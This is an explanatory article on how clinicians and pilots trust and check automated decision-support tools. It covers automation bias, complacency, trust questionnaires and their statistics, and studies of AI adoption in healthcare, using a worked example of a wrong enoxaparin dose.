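# Trust in Automated Decision Support and How Clinicians and Pilots Check It

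## Trust, use and checking: the basic ideas

A decision-support tool gives a person a diagnosis, calculation, recommendation or warning and leaves the decision to them. Clinicians and pilots use many such tools. Prescribing software shows a drug-interaction alert when a doctor orders two drugs that are dangerous together. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a preset limit. An image reader marks a suspected tumour on an X-ray. An assistant built on a large language model (a program that generates text from patterns in very large collections of writing) answers a clinical question or drafts a message to a patient. In the cockpit, a flight management system computes the route, speeds and fuel, and can pass the result to the autopilot. A ground-proximity warning sounds when the aircraft is closing on terrain. A take-off performance calculator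 uses the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather to work out how much thrust the crew needs and at what speed to lift the nose.

All of these are sometimes wrong, and hospitals and airlines expect the person who receives the output to notice. Older medical tools follow fixed rules. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) give interaction checks, dosing aids and threshold alarms as examples, and note that unusual cases often needed a person to decide. Newer tools do more of the work themselves. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as changing from decision-maker to reviewer, who accepts, rejects or revises a drafted diagnosis or message instead of writing it. This is safe only if people review well and consistently, and AHRQ warns that they do not always do so.

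### An example: the wrong dose

Suppose a doctor is treating an 80-kilogram patient for a blood clot. She opens an order for enoxaparin, a blood thinner that leaves the body through the kidneys, and the prescribing software suggests the standard dose of 80 milligrams twice a day. But this patient's kidneys have failed over the past week, and the software has used a blood test from an earlier admission. The usual dose for kidneys this weak is 80 milligrams once a day, so the suggestion is double what the patient should get and could cause a serious bleed. To catch the mistake, the doctor needs this morning's blood test and a drug reference, which are two screens away.

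### Trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals when she is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. The agent may be a person or a machine. For example, a doctor trusts dosing software when she expects it to give her patient a safe dose, though she cannot be sure that it will and a mistake would do harm. She would not need to trust it if she could see at a glance that the dose was right, or if a wrong dose did not matter.

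Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the act of depending on someone. Lee and See objected that these definitions mix trust up with other influences on behaviour, such as workload or a person's confidence in her own skill. They borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the tool produce an attitude, which is trust. This attitude produces an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

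Lee and See named three kinds of information that trust rests on: performance (how well the tool has done so far), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A doctor who knows only that the software has been right for months has no reason to hesitate over the enoxaparin order, but a colleague who knows that it uses the last kidney test on file, however old, has a very good reason to.

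Calibration is how well a person's trust matches how often the tool is right. Overtrust exceeds what the tool can do, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See added that trust also varies in how specific it is to one function of a system or to one moment. For example, a dosing tool that is right for nearly every patient may be wrong for most patients whose kidney function is changing fast. A doctor whose overall trust in the tool is perfectly calibrated would still be mistaken to trust it as much for these patients.

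People also differ in their propensity to trust, which is their general tendency to trust automation before they have used a particular tool. The evidence that Lee and See reviewed does not support the idea that more trusting people are more careless. In one experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of "complacency" towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggested, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

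### Adoption and dependence

Adoption means using a tool regularly at work. An intention to adopt is what people report in a survey, while actual adoption is what they do, and the two can differ for mundane reasons. A doctor may say in a survey that she would gladly use a dosing tool, but her hospital may never buy it. Or the hospital may switch one on for every order, whatever she thinks of it.

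Once the tool is available, dependence means using it or acting in line with its output. Lee and See call this behaviour reliance, and their central claim is that trust guides it without fully determining it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a tool they distrust, so reliance alone doesn't show trust. Our doctor, for example, may distrust the suggested dose and intend to look it up, but take a phone call about another patient and sign the order anyway.

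Research on alarms uses "reliance" more narrowly. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* separates two responses to a warning system, using a simplified cockpit warning of carburettor ice as its example. Compliance is following the tool's alert or recommendation, as when the warning comes on and the pilot applies heat to the carburettor. Reliance is taking no extra precaution while the tool gives no alert or indicates that all is well, as when the warning light stays dark and the pilot does not look for ice. The doctor complies if she accepts the suggested 80 milligrams twice a day. She relies if she types in that dose herself and takes the absence of a warning to mean that it is safe.

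The two behaviours respond to different failures. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, describes research in which false alarms and missed hazards affect dependence through independent psychological processes. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, call the attitudes behind the two behaviours trust in signals and trust in nonsignals. They propose that errors affect dependence through trust only where the operator faces a clear choice and takes some risk by depending on the system. If they are right, a single trust score may hide the difference between the two attitudes, since a doctor can take every warning seriously and still doubt that all is well when the system gives no warning.

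### Checking, and two kinds of error

Verification, or checking, means comparing a tool's output with independent information before acting on it. The information must be independent because if the doctor in the example reopens the software's own dosing screen, she will see the same figure, calculated from the same old blood test. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, studied the kind of checking she needs to do, which is using drug references to confirm that a prescription is safe. Monitoring is looser. It means looking at the tool or its raw data while it works, as a pilot scans the instruments while the autopilot flies. Researchers usually measure monitoring by recording eye movements.

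When checking fails, a user can make an omission error, which is missing a problem because the tool did not report it, or a commission error, which is following the tool's wrong output. The outdated blood test can cause either one. The doctor makes a commission error if she accepts the double dose when the software proposes it, and an omission error if she enters the double dose herself and does not notice the problem because the software gives no warning. The participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing software, made both kinds of error, missing errors that the software had not flagged and acting on clinically incorrect alerts.

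Some authors define commission more strictly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reserves the term for cases where clinicians follow wrong advice despite already having information that contradicts it. Under that definition, a doctor who follows wrong advice without opening the blood test that contradicts it has made a different kind of error. The wider definition is more useful for studying checking, because people so often go wrong by not looking at the information available.

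Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Skipping a check is sensible if the tool almost never errs and an error would be harmless. In some emergencies there is no time to check. For example, a crew that hears a ground-proximity warning in cloud should climb first and investigate afterwards. To call someone complacent, an observer needs to know how often the person checked, how often the tool fails, how much harm a failure would do, and how much time and effort a check takes.

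Automation bias is using a tool's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. A complacent doctor does not look at the kidney test, while a doctor with automation bias may have it open but give it little weight because the software has already supplied an answer. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tie each idea to one type of failure, so that incorrect advice triggers automation bias and missing advice reflects complacency. This pairing is not settled, and other researchers trace both kinds of error to both causes.

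They also disagree about when complacency and bias arise. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify. This should worry anyone who plans to rely on doctors to catch language models' errors, because a doctor can look up a dose in a minute but needs far longer to test a page of fluent clinical reasoning. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on infectious-disease consultation, predicts that clinicians will overlook the false statements these models produce. Its example is starting antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal infection.

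Alarm fatigue is a slower or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that required no action. Suppose the software has the right blood test and correctly warns that the dose is too high, but the doctor closes the warning unread because the previous twenty-nine that shift needed no action. Wong and colleagues link frequent, unspecific alerts to this kind of fatigue and low trust, and report that clinicians override many medication warnings. A tool's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are true. It can be low even for a sensitive detector if the hazard is rare.

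### Use, misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the vocabulary that most of this research has used since. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they named false alarms as a common cause. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. A hospital that installed the dosing tool and then cut the pharmacist who used to review the orders would probably be an example. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so designers and managers sometimes share responsibility when a doctor fails to check.

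According to Lee and See, overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. In the dose example, both overtrust and distrust can cause harm.

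| What the software does | The doctor goes along without checking | The doctor disregards it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the right dose | Safe order, time saved | More work, and a chance that her own figure is wrong |
| Suggests a double dose | Commission error | No harm, if her own figure is right |
| Warns of a real overdose | She corrects the order | The overdose reaches the patient |
| Warns about a safe order | Commission error: the patient gets too little | Safe order, but she has learned to dismiss warnings |
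| Stays silent about an overdose | Omission error | She finds the overdose, if she looks |

Disuse causes real losses. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing errors, and a doctor who ignores every alert loses that benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, observed that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much. A campaign to raise trust in general would therefore help some users and endanger others.

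### What people report and what they check

Trust is comparatively easy to ask about, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. But safety depends on behaviour, such as whether the doctor opens the blood test or the pilot looks at a second instrument. How well do people's answers about trust predict whether they check?

Surveys can be a poor guide to how people check automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) recounts a simulator study in which researchers reminded pilots before they flew that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. The engine fault display then showed a false fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine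 running. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both attitude and behaviour and found that the correlation between the two across people was, on average, quite low.

Much of the evidence comes from aviation, where cockpit automation gave researchers an early chance to watch skilled people supervise machines. In a study of air traffic control, the US National Academies noted that effects known from the cockpit had also appeared in medical systems, but cautioned that not all of them would apply to air traffic controllers. Some may not apply in hospitals either.

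An airline crew has two pilots, and its procedures set out who flies, who monitors and who cross-checks an entry. A doctor often signs an order alone, although a pharmacist or nurse may catch a mistake later. Pilots return regularly to the simulator to rehearse failures, while few clinicians get comparable practice with a faulty tool. Alarms are much rarer in a cockpit than on a hospital ward, where monitors may sound all day. A doctor can often dismiss an alert or never open an assistant, but a pilot flies with the equipment in the aircraft and under company rules about its use, so pilots seldom choose for themselves whether to adopt a tool. Lee and See cite a study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did, so laboratory results from students need careful interpretation in both fields.

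## How questionnaires measure trust in automation

In most trust questionnaires, a person reads a list of statements about a tool, or about automation in general, and marks how much she agrees with each one. The researcher converts the marks to numbers and adds or averages them. The meaning of the score depends on the statements, which differ a good deal between questionnaires. Some are about one tool the person has just used. Others are about her general tendency to trust automation, or attitudes that might make her slow to check it.

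### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed research on trust in automation and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as the person's workload, the risk in the task and how confident they feel that day. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular tool, including what they heard about it before first using it.

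All three layers may affect the doctor with the enoxaparin order. She may like automation in general, be unusually busy tonight, and have seen the software get hundreds of doses right. If she says she trusts the software, a researcher can't tell from that answer alone how much each layer contributed. Researchers try to separate the layers by wording the statements carefully and by giving one questionnaire before people first see the tool and another after they have used it.

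### The Jian checklist

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, built what became the most widely used of these questionnaires. They started from ordinary words instead of a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped sort a long list of words by whether they related to trust. Then 120 students rated how strongly each of 96 words suggested trust or distrust. Another 30 students each judged the similarity of all 435 pairs of the 30 strongest words. The researchers grouped the words that the students judged similar and wrote one statement for each of the twelve groups.

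The first five statements express distrust, such as being wary of the system, and the other seven express trust, such as finding the system dependable. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The 1998 report gave no rule for combining the ratings. Researchers who want a single score usually reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, so that a 7 for "wary" counts as 1, and then average all twelve.

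Suppose our doctor fills in the checklist a month after she caught the double dose. She has learned that the software sometimes uses old blood tests. She still finds it reliable for most patients, and she doesn't think that anyone designed it to fool her, but she is very wary of it. A colleague who has never noticed the problem holds mild opinions about everything. Their answers might look like this:

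| Statement (shortened) | Doctor's answer | Counts as | Colleague's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is deceptive | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| It behaves in an underhanded way | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| I am suspicious of it | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| I am wary of it | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| It will cause harm | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| I am confident in it | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| It provides security | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| It has integrity | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
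| It is dependable | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| It is reliable | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| I can trust it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| I am familiar with it | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **60** | | **60** |

The doctor and the colleague both score 60 out of a possible 84, an average of 5.0 per statement, but one would expect the doctor to look up the next dose and the colleague to sign it. The difference appears only if the researcher scores the two groups of statements separately. The doctor then averages higher than the colleague on both trust (5.7 against 5.0) and distrust (4.0 against 3.0).

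The example also shows problems with the wording. Fourteen of the doctor's 60 points come from her denying that a dosing calculator is deceptive or underhanded. These words suit a person who might have bad motives, and few users would apply them to a calculator, however often it was wrong. Her 7 for familiarity also raises her trust score, although she has become familiar with a fault. The full version of the third statement covers suspicion of the system's "intent, action, or outputs", so a doctor who doubts only the outputs has no clear way to answer.

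The order of the statements may also cause error. All five distrust statements come first, so respondents consider deception and harm before they reach reliability. This could influence their later answers, or lead them to mark the first five alike without much thought. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that ratings on the checklist were skewed towards trust. They also counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, so any bias in the checklist probably affects much of the literature. Such a skew matters more when a researcher treats the score as an absolute level, for example by taking an average of 5 as proof that clinicians trust a tool, than when she compares two versions of the tool on the same checklist.

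### Are trust and distrust opposites?

A single score makes sense only if distrust is simply the absence of trust. Jian and colleagues thought that they had shown this. When the students rated words for trust and distrust in machines, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of −0.95. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and −1 means that one thing always falls in step as the other rises.)

But this was a correlation across words. A word like "honesty" suggested trust about as strongly as it suggested the opposite of distrust, which doesn't show that a person who rates a real tool as reliable will also deny being wary of it. The students never rated the twelve finished statements, and none of them was judging a particular machine.

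Later researchers had people rate particular systems using the statements, then used factor analysis to find which answers rise and fall together. They have repeatedly found two groups of answers, which match the trust statements and the distrust statements. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found both groups in American adults' ratings of AI applications. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* also found both, in samples of 310 and 508 adults.

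The two groups could also result from how the statements are worded. People often answer negatively worded statements differently from positive ones whatever the subject, and on this checklist every distrust statement is negative and every trust statement is positive. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* acknowledges that this could explain its two factors, but still treats the checklist as fit for measuring trust in AI with one overall score. Either way, a researcher loses little by reporting the two averages separately, and could then tell our two doctors apart.

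### The Chancey scale, and whether it measures the same thing

Chancey and colleagues (2017) based their questionnaire on Lee and See's theory that trust has three bases: performance, process and purpose. They adapted most of it from three of the five parts of Madsen and Gregor's (2000) 25-item questionnaire about trust in computers. Respondents to that earlier questionnaire used a 12-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". In paraphrase, the performance statements concern whether the tool works well and predictably, the process statements whether the user understands how it behaves, and the purpose statements whether the user would have faith in it regardless of its record. Researchers can score each basis separately or combine all three.

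This suits the dosing example better than the Jian checklist does, since the doctor could give the software a high score for understanding and a low one for faith. But understanding why the software fails would still count towards trust, as familiarity does on the Jian checklist.

In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) tested whether the two questionnaires measure the same thing. They pooled the answers of 129 students from four experiments with a simple flight simulator. In each, the students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while an imperfect automatic alert helped them watch a set of gauges. The students filled in both questionnaires after using the same alert, so if both measured one attitude, a student who scored high on one should have scored high on the other.

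The overall scores were only weakly related. The trust statements on the Jian checklist predicted all three of Chancey's bases to a small or medium degree, but the distrust statements predicted none of them. Yamani and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use the Jian checklist to test arguments based on Lee and See's theory.

In some of these experiments, the findings depended on the questionnaire. In one, students who handled three tasks at once reported more trust on the Jian checklist than students who handled two, but the groups' scores on the Chancey scale did not differ. In another, students reported less trust on the Chancey scale when the joystick task was harder, but their scores on the Jian checklist did not differ.

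These results call for some caution because Chancey co-wrote the paper, the participants were students, and the alert was far simpler than most clinical software. The analysis also does not establish which questionnaire better predicts what people do. It does show that two studies can both report "trust in automation" but measure different things.

Researchers usually give both questionnaires after people have used a tool, intending to measure what Hoff and Bashir call learned trust. But in one of these experiments, students' ratings on both questionnaires fell when the joystick task became harder, even though the alert stayed 70% reliable. Their scores must therefore have reflected their situation as well. Neither questionnaire has separate statements for situational trust, so a hospital that surveyed its doctors during a busy winter might record a fall in trust that had nothing to do with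 the software.

### Propensity and complacency scales

To measure dispositional trust, researchers ask people about automation in general before they use the tool. Jessup and colleagues (2019) adapted a questionnaire about technology into six statements about automation, which respondents rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). An example of this kind of statement, taken from a similar six-item scale, is that the respondent's tendency to trust machines is high. A high score is meant to show that a person starts out trusting automation, whatever the tool.

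In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 US Army aviators the Jessup scale before a set of simulated flying tasks and the Jian checklist after each of four trials. Aviators with higher Jessup propensity scores tended to report more trust afterwards, though the link was barely significant with so few people, and neither score predicted how much they used the automation. Ranes and colleagues place propensity under the initial part of learned trust in Hoff and Bashir's model, though dispositional trust is a more natural category for it. Their choice is understandable, because a person's general opinion of automation depends a lot on the machines they have already used.

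In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to trust in the AI applications, while a tendency to trust machines was related to it fairly consistently. The tool seems to matter more than the person using it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found that trust had an average correlation of 0.41 with characteristics of the automation and 0.16 with characteristics of the person.

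The fourth instrument, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman presented in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), has the more ambitious aim of measuring a person's potential for complacency through their attitudes to everyday automation. Respondents rate statements from 1 to 5, including one about feeling safer depositing money in a cash machine than handing it to a bank clerk. Singh and colleagues meant a high total to identify people likely to monitor automation too little. They found four groups of statements in the answers of 139 people and named the groups confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

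Someone with a favourable opinion of cash machines may still check what they do. The scale is also dated, since some of its statements mention video recorders and library card catalogues. A revised version, published about 25 years later, has ten new statements that name no device. In an online test with 475 people, these statements formed two scales that were almost unrelated. One concerns handing work to automation when busy. The other concerns monitoring and includes the statement that it is a waste of time to keep watching an automated system.

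The developers also asked these people how closely they would watch automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do. People who scored higher on the new monitoring scale said they would watch less closely, with a correlation of −0.38. The correlation for the original complacency scale was only −0.08. The original scale correlated much more strongly with the general propensity to trust machines (0.54), so it may largely have measured dispositional trust. The new scale looks more promising, but this comparison relied on survey answers about imagined situations.

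### What Cronbach's alpha shows

When researchers report that a questionnaire is reliable, they usually mean that it has a high Cronbach's alpha. Alpha measures internal consistency, which is how far a person's answers to the different statements agree. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and researchers commonly treat 0.7 or more as acceptable. If all statements have the same spread of answers, the formula is

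alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them, after reversing the negative ones.

Alpha rises with the number of statements. If r is 0.5, three statements give an alpha of 0.75 and twelve give 0.92, even though the answers agree no better. A high alpha also does not show that the statements measure a single attitude. Suppose that the Jian checklist's five distrust statements correlate at 0.7 with one another, as do its seven trust statements, but that the correlation between any distrust statement and any trust statement is only 0.2. The average over all pairs is then about 0.43, which gives an alpha of 0.90. Most journals would accept this without comment, although the checklist would be measuring two fairly separate attitudes. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports an alpha of 0.94 or 0.95 for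 the checklist in each of four studies, but these high values are a weak argument for using one overall score.

Alpha also cannot show that a questionnaire predicts behaviour, because the formula includes no measure of behaviour. If a researcher asked drivers in ten slightly different ways whether they are careful, the answers would agree closely and alpha would be excellent, but she would still know nothing about how they drive. A low alpha is more informative, because it is a sign that the total score is mostly noise. Alpha can also differ between groups of people. Three of the four parts of the original complacency scale had alphas between 0.85 and 0.95 among Singh and colleagues' respondents, but below 0.4 among the 475 people who tried the revision.

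Researchers have to test separately whether a questionnaire is valid, meaning that it predicts something outside itself. Jian and colleagues described a good test in 1998, in which a researcher would make an automated system gradually worse and see whether people both relied on it less and gave it lower ratings. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports part of such a test. Participants read short descriptions of AI applications, including a medical diagnosis app, that performed well or badly. They gave the poor versions much lower scores on the checklist, and their scores predicted whether they said they would use the application. But they never used one, so the study did not test whether they would rely less on the poor versions.

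### Home-made questions and short scales

A busy clinician will not answer twelve questions about trust as part of a longer survey, so health researchers often write two or three of their own. Researchers in other fields often do the same. In a review cited in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, Kohn and colleagues (2021) counted 30 separate scales for trust in technology but found that researchers most often used custom measures, many of them a single question.

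Studies are hard to compare when researchers write their own questions. Suppose one hospital asks its doctors whether they trust AI to support diagnosis, and 70% agree. Another asks whether they would act on an AI recommendation that they had no time to check, and 30% agree. The first question is about an attitude and the second about a willingness to take a risk, so the same doctors could easily have given both answers. The results therefore do not show that the second hospital's doctors are more sceptical. The doctors may also have had different tools in mind, since "AI" could mean an image reader to a radiologist and a chatbot to a family doctor.

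Trust surveys that ask different questions are hard to compare because researchers don't share a definition of trust. A review that Wong and colleagues mention gathered over 300 definitions. Statistical pooling doesn't make the surveys comparable, because the questions still differ even when the scores are on the same numerical scale. Home-made questions are more useful within one hospital. If a hospital asks its doctors the same question about the same dosing tool every six months, a large drop in scores is worth investigating.

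*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers have used the Jian checklist, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. A study that drops the familiarity statement, or cuts the scale from seven points to five, may still cite the original as evidence that the altered version works.

Kohn and colleagues recommended that researchers who need a short measure take statements from a tested scale. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* shortened the Jian checklist to three statements: that the respondent is confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable, and that she can trust it. The short version had an alpha of 0.97. It distinguished good assistants from bad ones and predicted stated intentions about as well as the full checklist. It is quick enough to repeat during a task, so researchers can follow how trust changes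 after an error.

However, all three statements come from the trust half of the checklist. The doctor who knows about the old blood tests would average 5.7 on these statements alone, and her colleague who doesn't know would average 5.0. A hospital that used the short scale to find staff who might trust the software too much would wrongly pick the doctor who knows about the old tests.

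## Trust and the decision to adopt a tool

Hospitals that survey trust in a new tool often want to know whether clinicians will use it. In most of these surveys, clinicians who report more trust also report a stronger intention to use the tool. There is much less evidence on whether they go on to use it.

### The acceptance model

Much of this research starts from the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which Venkatesh and colleagues assembled in 2003 from eight earlier theories. It predicts a person's intention to use a technology from four beliefs:

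- Performance expectancy is the belief that the technology will improve one's work. A doctor has it if she thinks that dosing software will make her prescribing safer or faster.
- Effort expectancy is the belief that the technology is easy to use. The name is misleading, since a high score means that she expects little effort.
- Social influence is the belief that people who matter, such as senior colleagues, think she should use it.
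- Facilitating conditions are the equipment, training and support that she believes she would have.

In the model, the first three affect use only through intention. Facilitating conditions can also affect use directly, because a doctor who intends to use the software can't if it won't run on the ward's computers. The model allows these links to vary with age, gender, experience and whether the person has a choice about using the technology. According to *Promoting Healthcare Workers' Adoption Intention of Artificial-Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis and Treatment* (Cheng, Li and Xu, 2022), UTAUT explains 70% of the variation in people's intentions to adopt information technology and 50% of the variation in adoption itself.

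Health researchers have added trust to the four beliefs because clinicians often cannot see how an AI tool reached its recommendation, and a wrong recommendation may hurt a patient. Our doctor could find the dosing software fast and easy to use, have colleagues who are keen on it and good technical support, and still not trust it with a patient whose kidneys are failing.

### Trust and intention in 17 studies

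Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, combined 17 studies of practitioners and medical students, with 18 separate samples and 3,871 people. Eleven of the studies came from Asia and only one from the United States. These are the results for the four UTAUT beliefs and for two additions, trust and perceived risk:

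| Belief | Samples | People | Correlation with intention | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10 | 1,840 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Performance expectancy | 16 | 3,295 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Social influence | 15 | 3,058 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Facilitating conditions | 6 | 1,048 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Effort expectancy | 15 | 3,058 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Perceived risk | 10 | 2,428 | −0.19 | −0.21 |

The last column allows for random noise in people's answers, which weakens any correlation between two questionnaires. The usual correction is

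corrected r = r / √(α₁ × α₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the Cronbach's alphas of the two questionnaires. If both are 0.90, a correlation of 0.66 becomes 0.73.

Trust had the strongest link with intention to use a tool, but the difference between trust (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.82) and performance expectancy (0.59 to 0.73) could be due to chance. When Dingel and colleagues compared several beliefs at once, trust also accounted for the largest share of the variation that each model explained, at 29% to 35%. The link between trust and intention was about equally strong for tools that only diagnose (0.72) and tools that also recommend treatment (0.70).

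Clinicians who saw more risk in a tool were only slightly less willing to use it. This seems surprising, because if trust matters because a tool might do harm, perceived risk should reduce willingness much more. Perhaps many clinicians see the risk clearly and expect to manage it by checking the tool. Or the trust questions may partly measure a general liking for AI, which would be associated with intention to use a tool whatever its risks.

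Only three of the 18 samples, with 478 people, covered actual use. Intention and use correlated at 0.75, or 0.85 after correction, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.00. Dingel and colleagues do not explain how the three studies measured use, and they note that this literature relies mainly on questionnaires. If clinicians reported both their intentions and their use, the remarkably high correlation may mostly reflect people's tendency to give consistent answers. Cheng and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, in which medium-to-large changes in intention led to only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

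Dingel and colleagues do not report a correlation between trust and actual use. Multiplying the correlation between trust and intention (0.73) by the one between intention and use (0.85) gives 0.62, but this assumes that trust affects use only through intention and that neither figure is inflated. Studies that observed behaviour have found a much weaker link. Dingel and colleagues also had too few samples to test whether results differ where use is compulsory, so the findings may not apply to a hospital that switches a tool on for every order.

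### Two answers on one form

In most of these studies, clinicians answered the questions about trust and intention on the same form and at the same time. This can inflate the correlation between trust and intention, an effect researchers call common method bias.

Cheng and colleagues surveyed 343 dental staff in the Chinese province of Anhui and found that trust in AI tools and intention to use them correlated at 0.60, but the questions measuring the two overlap. Staff rated statements from 1 to 5. One of the twelve trust statements was "I can always rely on AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment", and one of the three intention statements was "I intend to use AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment in the future". It would be strange to agree with the first and reject the second. The study's definition of trust also includes being willing to act on the tool's recommendations, which is close to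 an intention to use it. The staff worked in departments that already had such tools, so the question about future use was partly about their present habits.

The other cause is that people bring the same habits and mood to every question on a form. Some agree with most statements, and many like to appear consistent. Suppose the true correlation between trust and intention is 0.40, but a general tendency to answer favourably, unrelated to either, accounts for a quarter of the variation in each score. The two scores would then correlate at 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.55. Correcting for noise would move the result further from the true figure, to 0.61 if both alphas were 0.90. This is because the tendency pushes all of a person's answers in the same direction, which raises alpha, and the formula can't separate it from a real attitude.

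Cheng and colleagues took precautions, such as keeping the answers anonymous and hiding the names of the scales. They also ran Harman's single-factor test, which measures how much of the variation in all the answers one underlying factor can explain. One factor explained 35%, below the customary limit of 50%. This is weak reassurance, because a shared tendency can raise a correlation substantially without accounting for half of all the variation. A statistical model with five separate factors fitted the answers far better than a model with one, which is better evidence that trust and intention were not simply the same thing. The correlation between them could still be too high. Asking about intention some weeks after trust would remove the effect of a passing mood, and measuring use from the software's records would remove much more of the bias.

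Dingel and colleagues quote a trust question about whether AI could provide "completely accurate" help with diagnosis, which overlaps more with performance expectancy than with intention. People who don't know a tool's faults will find it easiest to agree, so those who seem keenest to adopt the tool may also be the least inclined to check it.

Intention is still worth measuring before a hospital buys a tool, because nobody there has used it yet and there is no behaviour to record. A survey also costs little compared with a licence and months of installation. As with trust scores, comparisons are safer than absolute levels. If surgeons report much lower intention than anaesthetists on the same form, the shared-method problem can't easily explain the gap, unless the two groups have different habits in answering questionnaires. Answers to the other UTAUT questions may also show what needs fixing.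 For example, low scores for facilitating conditions are a reason to arrange training before the tool arrives. Once clinicians have the tool, the hospital can check its records of what they do with it.

### What American doctors report using

In 2023, 2024 and 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed US doctors about their current use of AI. Its press release on the latest survey, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, states that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% in 2023. But the full report, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the 81% "any awareness or use".

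The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about which of 17 AI applications they incorporate into their practice, 72% chose at least one and 9% were unsure what their practice offered, which together make up the 81%.

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one AI application | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what the practice offers | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
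| None | 62% | 34% | 19% |

Reported use therefore nearly doubled, from 38% to 72%. Even this comparison is inexact, because the AMA added the "unsure" option in 2024 and two more applications in 2026, when it also began to count partly completed questionnaires. The figures are also self-reports, and "your practice" is ambiguous. A doctor whose clinic has a tool for summarising charts might tick that box even if she never opens it.

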